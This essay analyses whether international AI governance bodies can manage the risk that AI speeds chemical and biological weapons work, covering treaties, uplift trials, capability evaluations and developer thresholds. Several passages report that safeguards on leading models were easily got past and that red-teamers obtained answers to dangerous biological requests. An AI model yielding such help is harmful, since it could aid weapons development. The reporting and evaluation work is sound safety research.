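# Can international AI governance bodies manage the risk that AI speeds up chemical and biological weapons development?

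## The weapons, the AI systems and the international bodies in question

Chemical weapons injure and kill by poisoning, and biological weapons by causing disease. Two treaties ban them, and nearly every state has joined both. The question now is whether AI systems make these weapons easier or quicker to develop, and whether an international body could manage that risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Lewis had dismissed calls for an international agreement on the subject as "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026).

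### Chemical and biological weapons

A chemical weapon works through toxicity. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The poison harms only those it reaches, so an attacker who wants more victims needs more poison.

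*Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025) describes a biological weapon as having two parts: an organism or toxin that causes disease, and a means of delivering it. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, and both treaties cover them. Unlike toxins, bacteria and viruses multiply, and some spread from person to person. Epidemiologists describe that spread with a reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If an attack infects N people directly, the n-th round of transmission adds N × Rⁿ cases. If R is zero, the total stays at N, as it does with a toxin. If R is 0.5, the rounds shrink and the total levels off at 2N. If R is 2, the tenth round alone adds 1,024 cases for every person infected at the start, unless immunity, treatment or quarantine has lowered R by then.

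Discussions of catastrophe often focus on biology. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Biological and chemical warfare overview* (2022) notes that the damage from past chemical and biological attacks stayed local, but warns that a genetically engineered pathogen might cause a pandemic of unprecedented size. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) found no published study that took a new human pathogen from AI design through to experimental validation.

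Chemical weapons programmes are also easier for inspectors to detect than biological ones. Lentzos explains that a chemical programme needs industrial plants and large stocks of munitions before it poses a serious military threat, and that aircraft and satellites can spot both. Biological programmes have varied widely in size, and the research, production and testing for a weapon look much like the work of developing a defence against one. However, a small group that wants only enough poison for a single chemical attack, rather than an arsenal, builds nothing that satellites could detect.

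Counting also helps less in biology. An inspector can compare a stock of chemicals with the amount its owner has declared, but a stock of microbes below a permitted limit could exceed it within hours. Negotiators raised this objection in the 1990s. Revill (2024) repeats it in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* and adds that the number of institutions is a problem. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 facility inspections a year. In 2022, about 17,000 institutions published papers on biology. Visiting each of them once at the OPCW's pace would take about 70 years. A real inspectorate would choose the riskiest sites, but states would first have to agree on which those are.

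### The two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans its 189 member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological or toxin weapons. It has no organisation to implement it, only a support unit with four staff, whose background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (United Nations, 2025) describes how the treaty works. Talks on a protocol to add compliance checks collapsed in 2001 (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, 2022).

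The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Each of its 193 members must send declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for that country, according to *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC). OPCW inspectors then check sites in person.

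Both treaties define a weapon by its purpose. Under the CWC's text, which the OPCW publishes, toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted use and holds them in types and amounts that fit that use. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Its great merit is that it bans even an unlisted substance as soon as someone makes it for a hostile purpose, whether a chemist or an AI model designed it. But purposes are hard to prove. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, argues that this difficulty and the resulting lack of verification (measures that let one party check whether another is keeping an agreement) are the BWC's critical weakness. The CWC's negotiators eased the problem by adding lists of chemicals and threshold quantities, which give inspectors something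 definite to look for.

### The AI systems

Two kinds of AI are relevant to this risk. General-purpose models handle many kinds of task. The familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots, which explain published science, help plan experiments, write code and suggest why a procedure failed. Biological AI models are trained mainly on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material. For example, AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, can generate long genetic sequences. Chemists have similar tools for designing molecules.

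The boundary between general-purpose AI and specialised biological tools is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on advanced AI, counts the most adaptable biological models as general-purpose because they can do many jobs within biology. It also describes AI agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own, which can operate specialised tools for a user who gives instructions in ordinary language. A language model that runs a protein-design tool may give a beginner some access to software that once required an expert.

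The distinction between the two families still matters for governance because the same safeguards do not work on both. Developers can train a chatbot to recognise and refuse dangerous requests. A biological model takes in and produces sequences, with no conversation in which a user might reveal a purpose. Chan and colleagues conclude that safety training devised for general-purpose models transfers poorly to biological ones.

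Who controls a model matters as much as what it can do. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can filter requests, keep records, close accounts and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. The developer cannot recall the model or control its use, and users can run it offline, unmonitored. Most biological AI tools are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though some developers limit access. For example, Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins. There is a strong case for openness, because academic laboratories with little money depend on tools that they can download, inspect and adapt.

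### Who gets help, and how much

How a model helps depends on the user's skills and resources. Novices, who have no laboratory training, gain information and troubleshooting advice but still lack the practical skill that experiments require. Trained scientists can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better, so Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices. Specialists in the relevant field already have the knowledge and mostly gain speed and breadth. State programmes start with staff, laboratories, money and secrecy. Organised groups fall between individuals and states because their members can pool skills and equipment.

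An international body can reach a novice only indirectly, through developers, suppliers and national police, whereas a state that runs a weapons programme may be a member of that body.

Uplift is the increase in someone's chance, speed or scale of success at a harmful task when they have an AI system, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. For the chance of success within a fixed time, there are two ways to express it:

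- as a difference: P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)
- as a ratio: P(success with AI) ÷ P(success without AI)

Relative and absolute increases can leave opposite impressions. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, a newspaper could truthfully report that the chance had tripled, or that it had risen by two percentage points and 97 attempts in 100 would still fail. The table compares this case with two others, using invented numbers throughout.

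| User | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference | Attempts | Extra successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 500 | 10 |
| Trained scientist | 10% | 20% | 2 | 10 points | 20 | 2 |
| State programme | 60% | 75% | 1.25 | 15 points | 2 | 0.3 |

The novice's chance of success rises by the largest ratio, but the state's rises by the most percentage points. The increase equals the starting chance multiplied by (ratio − 1), so even a high ratio adds little to a tiny starting chance. A 60% chance cannot triple, because the result would exceed 100%. Chan and colleagues argue that real states may receive less relative uplift because they are already capable, but that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced laboratories.

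The last two columns show why neither measure is enough to determine the danger, which also depends on how many people try and how much harm each success would do. Nobody knows either figure with any confidence. The harm matters as well as the number of successes because one epidemic could be far worse than ten small poisonings.

Estimates of uplift also depend on the time limit and the baseline. If AI lets a programme that would have succeeded anyway finish in two years instead of four, it provides no uplift over a decade but a great deal over three years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives internet access alone as a typical baseline in uplift studies, which suits the question of what AI adds in general. A regulator deciding about one new model needs to know what it adds to the older models that users may already have on their own machines. If a novice's chance of success is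 1% with the internet alone, 2.5% with models that anyone can download and 3% with the new one, AI as a whole adds two percentage points, but withholding the new model would lower the chance by only half a point.

### What an international body would have to do

An international AI governance body is a standing organisation or arrangement among states that studies, tests, sets rules for or inspects AI systems. Such a body could have up to five functions. It can assess by studying the evidence and testing models, and inform by passing its findings to the governments and companies that need them. It can set rules, such as requiring developers to add safeguards when a model's dangerous abilities exceed a certain level. It can also verify that states and developers follow the rules, and enforce them by penalising breaches. States tend to have to commit more for each successive function, from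 providing experts and access to models for assessment to accepting enforcement penalties that they may one day face themselves.

No single organisation has to do all five. After more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California in April 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) called for a standing forum in which AI developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Such a forum would assess and inform, and might draft rules, but another body would have to inspect and punish. A body that uses AI to police the older treaties has a different job. In 2025 the United States invited countries to join an AI initiative to help monitor and enforce the BWC, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey from the Stockholm International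 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Such an initiative would use AI for inspection, but might not examine the AI models that could help someone make a weapon.

Managing a risk means reducing it to a level that people can tolerate. Arms control has never abolished a risk entirely. Revill accepts that no affordable and politically acceptable system could guarantee the detection of every biological weapon, but holds that an imperfect one would still be a valuable defence. Deciding how much risk is tolerable is a political judgement that involves weighing AI's dangers against its benefits, because some of the AI abilities that might help a weapon-maker also help people develop medicines.

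Whether a body can manage the risk in this sense, alone or with others, depends on seven conditions. Each is a matter of degree and may hold for one kind of user or model but not another.

1. AI gives material help. If uplift is negligible for every kind of user, there is nothing for the body to manage. The size of the help remains very uncertain, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but in 2025 several large developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would assist novices.

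2. The help can be measured before release. Afterwards may be too late, above all for open-weight models. Direct experiments could breach the weapons treaties or national security law, and their results can be information hazards, true information whose spread could help someone do harm. Researchers therefore often test people on harmless stand-in tasks.

3. Findings reach those who can act. Companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments and international organisations can respond, Herzog and colleagues observe, so a great deal depends on what companies pass on and to whom.

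4. Some body has the mandate and the members. It needs authority over AI systems as well as over finished weapons, and its members must include the states where the leading developers work.

5. It acts in time. Developers can release several models in a year, while the BWC's full review conferences take place about every five.

6. Its rules cover the tools that matter. Rules written for hosted chatbots would miss most biological models. They would also miss the firms that make synthetic DNA, whose checks on orders and customers, known as synthesis screening, come at the point where a design on a screen becomes physical material.

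7. Breaches are detected and cost something. A state or company that expects to go unnoticed, or to be noticed and left alone, has little reason to give up an advantage that its rivals might keep.

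## How much AI helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon

The first of the seven conditions is that AI gives material help. It could help with knowledge (explaining why an experiment failed), with design (proposing a genetic sequence or a molecule) or with laboratory work, which a person must do by hand or program a robot to do. The evidence so far suggests that AI helps much more with knowledge and design than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues reach the same view in their review and warn against directly comparing uplift figures from different studies, because some researchers set written tests and others put people in a laboratory.

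### A laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

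The participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out a large effect of AI in either direction.

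The difference between the groups is 4/77 − 5/76, or −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance alone would move the difference from one trial to the next, is usually calculated as

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p is each group's success rate and n its size. Here that comes to 3.8 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, of −8.8 to +6.1 points.

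If AI had doubled the internet group's 6.6%, the difference would have been +6.6 points, just outside that interval. However, the formula for that interval is unreliable when so few people succeed. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable for small counts, gives −9.9 to +6.9 points, which includes a doubling. The 6.6% is also uncertain. If the true rate without AI was 4%, a doubling would add only four points. Hong and colleagues allow for this by reporting the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, which is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

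Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in the trial, the core three and two simpler ones, in a single statistical model. They estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The table shows their ratios, along with differences calculated from their counts.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval | Does the interval include a doubling? |
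|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in core completion, usual formula | −1.4 points | −8.8 to +6.1 | No, narrowly |
| Difference in core completion, Newcombe's method | −1.4 points | −9.9 to +6.9 | Yes, narrowly |
| Ratio of core completion rates | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Yes |
| Ratio for the core tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | Yes |
| Ratio for a typical task, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | Yes |

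An analysis researchers devise after seeing the data deserves less weight than one they planned beforehand, although other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The pooled model still gives a rough upper limit, since it makes a fivefold uplift for novices using mid-2025 AI models look very unlikely.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of finishing. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, at the rates they actually saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect.

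The results on partial progress are slightly more informative. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. The researchers monitored 22 stages across the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached 21 of them. One significant result among many comparisons could be luck, but such a consistent pattern is hard to explain if AI gave no help at all.

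A real attacker would face a harder job than these volunteers, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But a determined person might get more out of the same tools, because the volunteers had only four hours of training in using language models and could not study between sessions, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

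Trials like this are also slow. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, puts the cost at $1.9 million and the work at more than a year of full-time effort by four people. By the time Hong and colleagues published, developers had released newer models.

### Why the novices failed

One explanation for the low success rates is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something and can hardly learn from text. If so, better chatbots will not remove this obstacle. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which fits the idea that novices needed to see the work done.

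Transcripts from the trial suggest that bad advice also mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, and RAND, an American research institute. The analysis concentrates on the DNA-assembly task, in which participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA from a supplied set and then join them. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. According to the trial's original coding, 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main difficulty.

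But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. From the notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and that another four had the right pieces but an unsuitable method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. It comes from one of the three tasks, and the other 17 people with a workable plan still failed. Even so, more than half of those who requested materials were trying something that could not succeed, however well they carried it out. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, describes a similar problem in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, saying the models often gave answers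 that "looked plausible but were wrong".

This matters for forecasting because developers can correct wrong advice more easily than they can teach someone to handle cells. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Their finding does not establish that a novice who received the better advice would finish the work, and no results from repeating the trial with 2026 models appear to be public.

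Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also scientists at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on their own laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial partly supports them. Its designers expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Fewer participants succeeded at producing the virus or assembling the DNA, and experts had overestimated how many would complete the whole sequence.

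Professional researchers also seem to gain less from AI in laboratory work than in desk work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

### Knowledge, planning and the newer models

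Novices gain far more from AI when the task is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little experience of complex biology on difficult problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming projects, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

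A low starting point makes a large ratio easier to reach. The participants also knew which condition they were in, and some found a few of the questions online. But the interval lies well above 1, so there is little doubt that novices gained on this kind of work.

The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about why experiments go wrong, illustrates both how AI can help novices and the limits of that help. According to Hindustan Times, leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took, while novices with language models scored 28%. The latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61%. Part of the gap between the novices and the models exists because the novices had older models, from mid-2025. But Chan and colleagues note that the leading model in the test's original study had already scored 43.8%, and the novices who could consult models of that generation scored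 much lower. They often failed to ask the right question or recognise the right answer, a weakness that better models or more practice could reduce.

Two earlier studies of attack planning found a much smaller effect than Zhang and colleagues did. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a slight gain over the internet, which was not statistically significant. They also report that a RAND exercise found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI. Better models may explain the difference, but the tasks differ too much for the three results to show a trend.

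Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with 20 novices, ten using the company's Beam model and ten using an existing model, Kimi K3. Each wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and assessors checked it for 14 features that a workable plan should contain. No one did any laboratory work. Because both groups used AI, the trial measures only how much more Beam helps than a model people can already use. With only ten people in each group, chance could easily explain a difference as large as three successes versus six. Reflection describes the study as not statistically significant and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

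Safeguards did little to hold back the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) likewise reports that researchers could get many of 14 leading models to answer dangerous biological requests that the models should have refused. This is evidence that safeguards fail, but it does not show how much the answers would help anyone, because the researchers did not compare people with and without AI. The paper's abstract also reports that the team made some of the designs in a laboratory, while its introduction states that the team did not carry out the synthesis.

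### Designing new viruses

The most striking evidence of how AI helps experts comes from *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (2026), in which King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested the designs, and sixteen worked, according to a summary from the journal *Science* in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural one, which is promising for medicine because many infections no longer respond to antibiotics.

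A genome is harder to design than a protein because its parts overlap and depend on each other, and a single mutation can stop the whole genome from working. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai, a synthetic biologist at the University of Manchester, calls the work a milestone that matters beyond bacteriophages, but notes that these genomes are relatively small. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, who wrote a commentary for *Science*, conclude, more worryingly, that people can now compose viral genomes with AI but the governance to steer this ability is not yet in place.

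The experiment produced bacteriophages, which do not infect people. To cause an epidemic, a virus would also have to multiply well in human cells, make people ill and spread from person to person, and a design that works in bacteria does not guarantee any of these. Chan and colleagues also cite work suggesting that one of the genome models succeeds only with sequences close to those that already exist in nature. Nor did the experiment measure uplift, because King and colleagues are specialists with an excellent laboratory, and there was no comparison team working without AI for the same length of time.

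Design tools therefore matter little to novices for now. State programmes, or groups that have recruited trained biologists, could use them to find a sequence worth testing sooner, but they would still have to make and test the candidates. They could also use known pathogens, so design tools matter most to an attacker who wants something that existing vaccines, treatments or detection methods would not handle.

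Automation may also gradually make hands-on lab skill less of a barrier. Chan and colleagues describe tests in which AI agents did better than the typical expert at designing DNA fragments and at writing instructions for laboratory robots. In three experiments, a robot followed instructions from an OpenAI model and assembled DNA with the intended sequence. Most novices in the Active Site trial failed at this kind of work. A novice would still need access to the robot and someone to maintain it.

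### Chemical weapons

There appears to be much less evidence on chemical weapons. In the best-known result, from 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI model for drug discovery could generate tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, including known agents and new ones. The result deserved attention because it showed how easily a medical tool can be put to hostile use, but it is weak evidence that AI helps someone make a weapon. A candidate molecule may be impossible to make or may not work as predicted, and thousands of new candidates don't help an attacker who lacks the skill to produce a known poison.

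The next step is to make the molecule in a laboratory, and there is some evidence from ordinary chemistry that AI can help. Chan and colleagues describe two systems, ChemCrow and Coscientist, in which GPT-4 used specialist software and robotic equipment to plan and carry out reactions. These systems show that a language model can run parts of a well-equipped laboratory, but not how much a novice without such a laboratory would gain. Both also relied on GPT-4, which is several generations old.

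*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) does treat chemistry as a separate field. It describes a trial in which non-specialists worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear problems, to compare an unreleased model against internet access. More than 2,000 people registered, and 527 became usable "red teams", the term for participants who play the attacker. That is large for a trial in this field, but if the organisers had spread the 527 evenly over the four subjects and three experimental groups, each group would have had about 44 in each subject. With groups of that size and a pass or fail outcome, a trial would detect a rise in success from 10% to 20% only about one time in four.

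The results of the biology trials can't simply be applied to chemical weapons. The obstacles to a chemical attack include making enough of the agent, handling it and getting the equipment, and the trials measured none of these. No numerical estimate of how much AI helps someone make a chemical weapon, high or low, currently has a sound basis.

### Whether using the weapon is the hard part

Lewis argues that even if AI makes these weapons easier to develop, it would matter little, because biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use". They are unpredictable and difficult to deploy, and they may infect the attacker. In his view, AI helps people design more sophisticated weapons but does not change those difficulties or the reasons not to use the weapons at all.

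He supports this by saying that past attacks have been rare, and counts only two, one in a salad bar and one in a subway car. He leaves out Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War and the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. Attacks have still been rare, though, and their rarity needs some explanation.

A simple model shows when the objection holds. Let M be the chance that an attacker makes a weapon and U the chance that he then uses it effectively. His overall chance of success is M × U. Since M cannot exceed 100%, help with making the weapon can multiply that chance by at most 1/M. If M is 90% and U is 5%, his overall chance is 4.5%, and even perfect help with making the weapon raises it only to 5%. Lewis describes a situation like this, where using the weapon effectively is the main obstacle. If making the weapon is the main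 obstacle instead, with M at 5% and U at 90%, the same help could raise his overall chance from 4.5% to 90%.

Which case applies depends on the attacker. For states, Lewis is probably right that making the weapon is the easier part, since some have assembled large stockpiles. For novices, making a biological weapon is difficult. Only nine of the 153 people in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks, even with eight weeks, a working laboratory and all the materials supplied. AI could raise novices' chances considerably if its help became reliable. Many would then face the second obstacle, delivery, and none of the trials tested whether AI would help with that.

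The second obstacle, delivery, also varies with the weapon. Poor delivery limits the damage from a poison, but it limits a contagious disease less because the first people infected spread it to others. The risk of the disease infecting the attacker's own side strongly deters military commanders, but only weakly deters someone who does not care who dies.

Lewis's opponents sometimes claim more than they can support. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, a 2026 brief from a commission of former American policymakers, says that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance across the whole process of engineering a pathogen. The written tests make it plausible that models can give such guidance, but the laboratory evidence does not yet show that people who receive it can act on it.

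In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters tried to account for both obstacles together. They judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it implies that most of the present risk comes from sources this uplift would not affect. If a share s of the risk came from people whose chances of success rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same, the total would be 1 + 4s times its old level, which equals 2 when s is a quarter. On that reading, keeping such help from novices would halve the risk in a world where AI offered it, but would not reduce the three-quarters of today's risk that comes from other sources.

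## Testing models for dangerous capabilities across borders

The second condition is that someone can measure how much a model would help with weapons development before it is released. The tool for this is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, or help a person do, in a dangerous field. AI companies already run many of these tests. An international body would need results that its members trust even when the model, the test and the tester come from different countries.

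### What the tests measure

The easiest evaluation to run is a set of questions, because experts write it once and a developer can then quickly test every new model on it. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* describes the Virology Capabilities Test as closer to a common standard than rival tests, because the large AI companies share it through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body for safety. The answers to its questions about failed experiments are hard to find by searching the web.

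A question set can measure a model's knowledge precisely. On 322 questions, a model that gets about half right has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/322), or 5.5 percentage points either way. But the score doesn't measure how much the model would help a novice. A low score is reassuring, since a model that cannot answer the questions can hardly teach a novice to answer them, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger because novices who consult a model often do worse than it does alone. High scores are also becoming common. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model of April 2026, reports that the model had saturated many of the company's tests, meaning it scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish it from a stronger model.

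In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days getting the most useful help they can from a model, and then they or other experts judge the results. Anthropic ran such an exercise for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results from the system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model. Half of the 32 participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages and half on one about rare earths. Each had up to 16 hours, for a total of up to 512 hours of specialists' time, not counting grading.

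The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, the estimate implies that Mythos 5.2 made the experts seven or eight times faster. However, this is based on the graders' opinion rather than a comparison with experts who worked without the model. The graders also thought the plans were poor, and gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

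Only a controlled trial, such as Active Site's, measures uplift directly, but it is also the slowest and most expensive method. METR's figure of $1.9 million for that trial works out at about $12,400 per participant, and the trial was still too small. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.1² = 196 people.

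At the same cost per person, a trial with two such groups would cost nearly $5 million.

Time is the tighter limit. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a US executive order of 2 June 2026 calls on companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, and lobbyists reportedly got that period reduced from 90 days. The laboratory work in the Active Site trial alone took eight weeks. In 30 days, testers can use question sets and expert red-teaming, but they must rely on trials of older models for laboratory evidence.

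Developers therefore combine methods to judge how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered uplift trials, expert red-teaming and several sets of biology questions. Anthropic still could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a dangerous level of capability, and it released the model with stronger safeguards.

### The developers' thresholds

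A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government must add safeguards or withhold a model. Anthropic calls this kind of requirement an "if-then commitment".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic has in mind perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The team it describes has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and the weapon could do at least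 as much harm as COVID-19.

At CB-1, Anthropic commits to filtering dangerous requests, controlling who is exempt from the filters, continuing to look for ways to defeat its own safeguards, and protecting the model from theft. At CB-2, it extends these protections to more kinds of use and sends policymakers recommendations for detecting the most worrying threats early.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar pair of thresholds. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and must also have them during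 development for a Critical model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models was published in its final form in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess chemical and biological risks from their most advanced models. Each company defines its own tiers of risk, decides which are acceptable and justifies the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office.

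### What companies have declared

Developers now treat their leading models as having passed the lower thresholds. OpenAI first did so in July 2025, when it classed ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, and it classed GPT-5 the same way a month later. It called the first decision a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

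Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. It treated Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

Judging whether a model has reached CB-2 has become harder. In June Anthropic called its judgement on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on earlier models, and wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it again decided, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. It made the same decision on Mythos 5.2 in November. In his review, thezvi agrees with the November decision but asks what score would have changed it, and doubts that this kind of test will identify the dangerous model when it comes. Anthropic partly concedes this in its policy, writing that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model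 has passed a threshold.

Anthropic (2026) also revised its definition of the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the release of Mythos 5, "to better track the threat model of concern". The earlier version covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to ConductAtlas' record of the change, *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new one requires the model to replace world-leading expertise from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification in one document but listed it as an updated threshold in its *Risk Report* (2026).

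The new wording can reasonably be defended because it describes the feared event more exactly. It also appears harder to meet, since a model can greatly help a team of experts without replacing the best specialist in the world. Mythos 5 might have been judged differently under the old definition. A company can revise its own policy freely, but an international body that borrowed the threshold would need to control the definition.

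### One test result under three schemes

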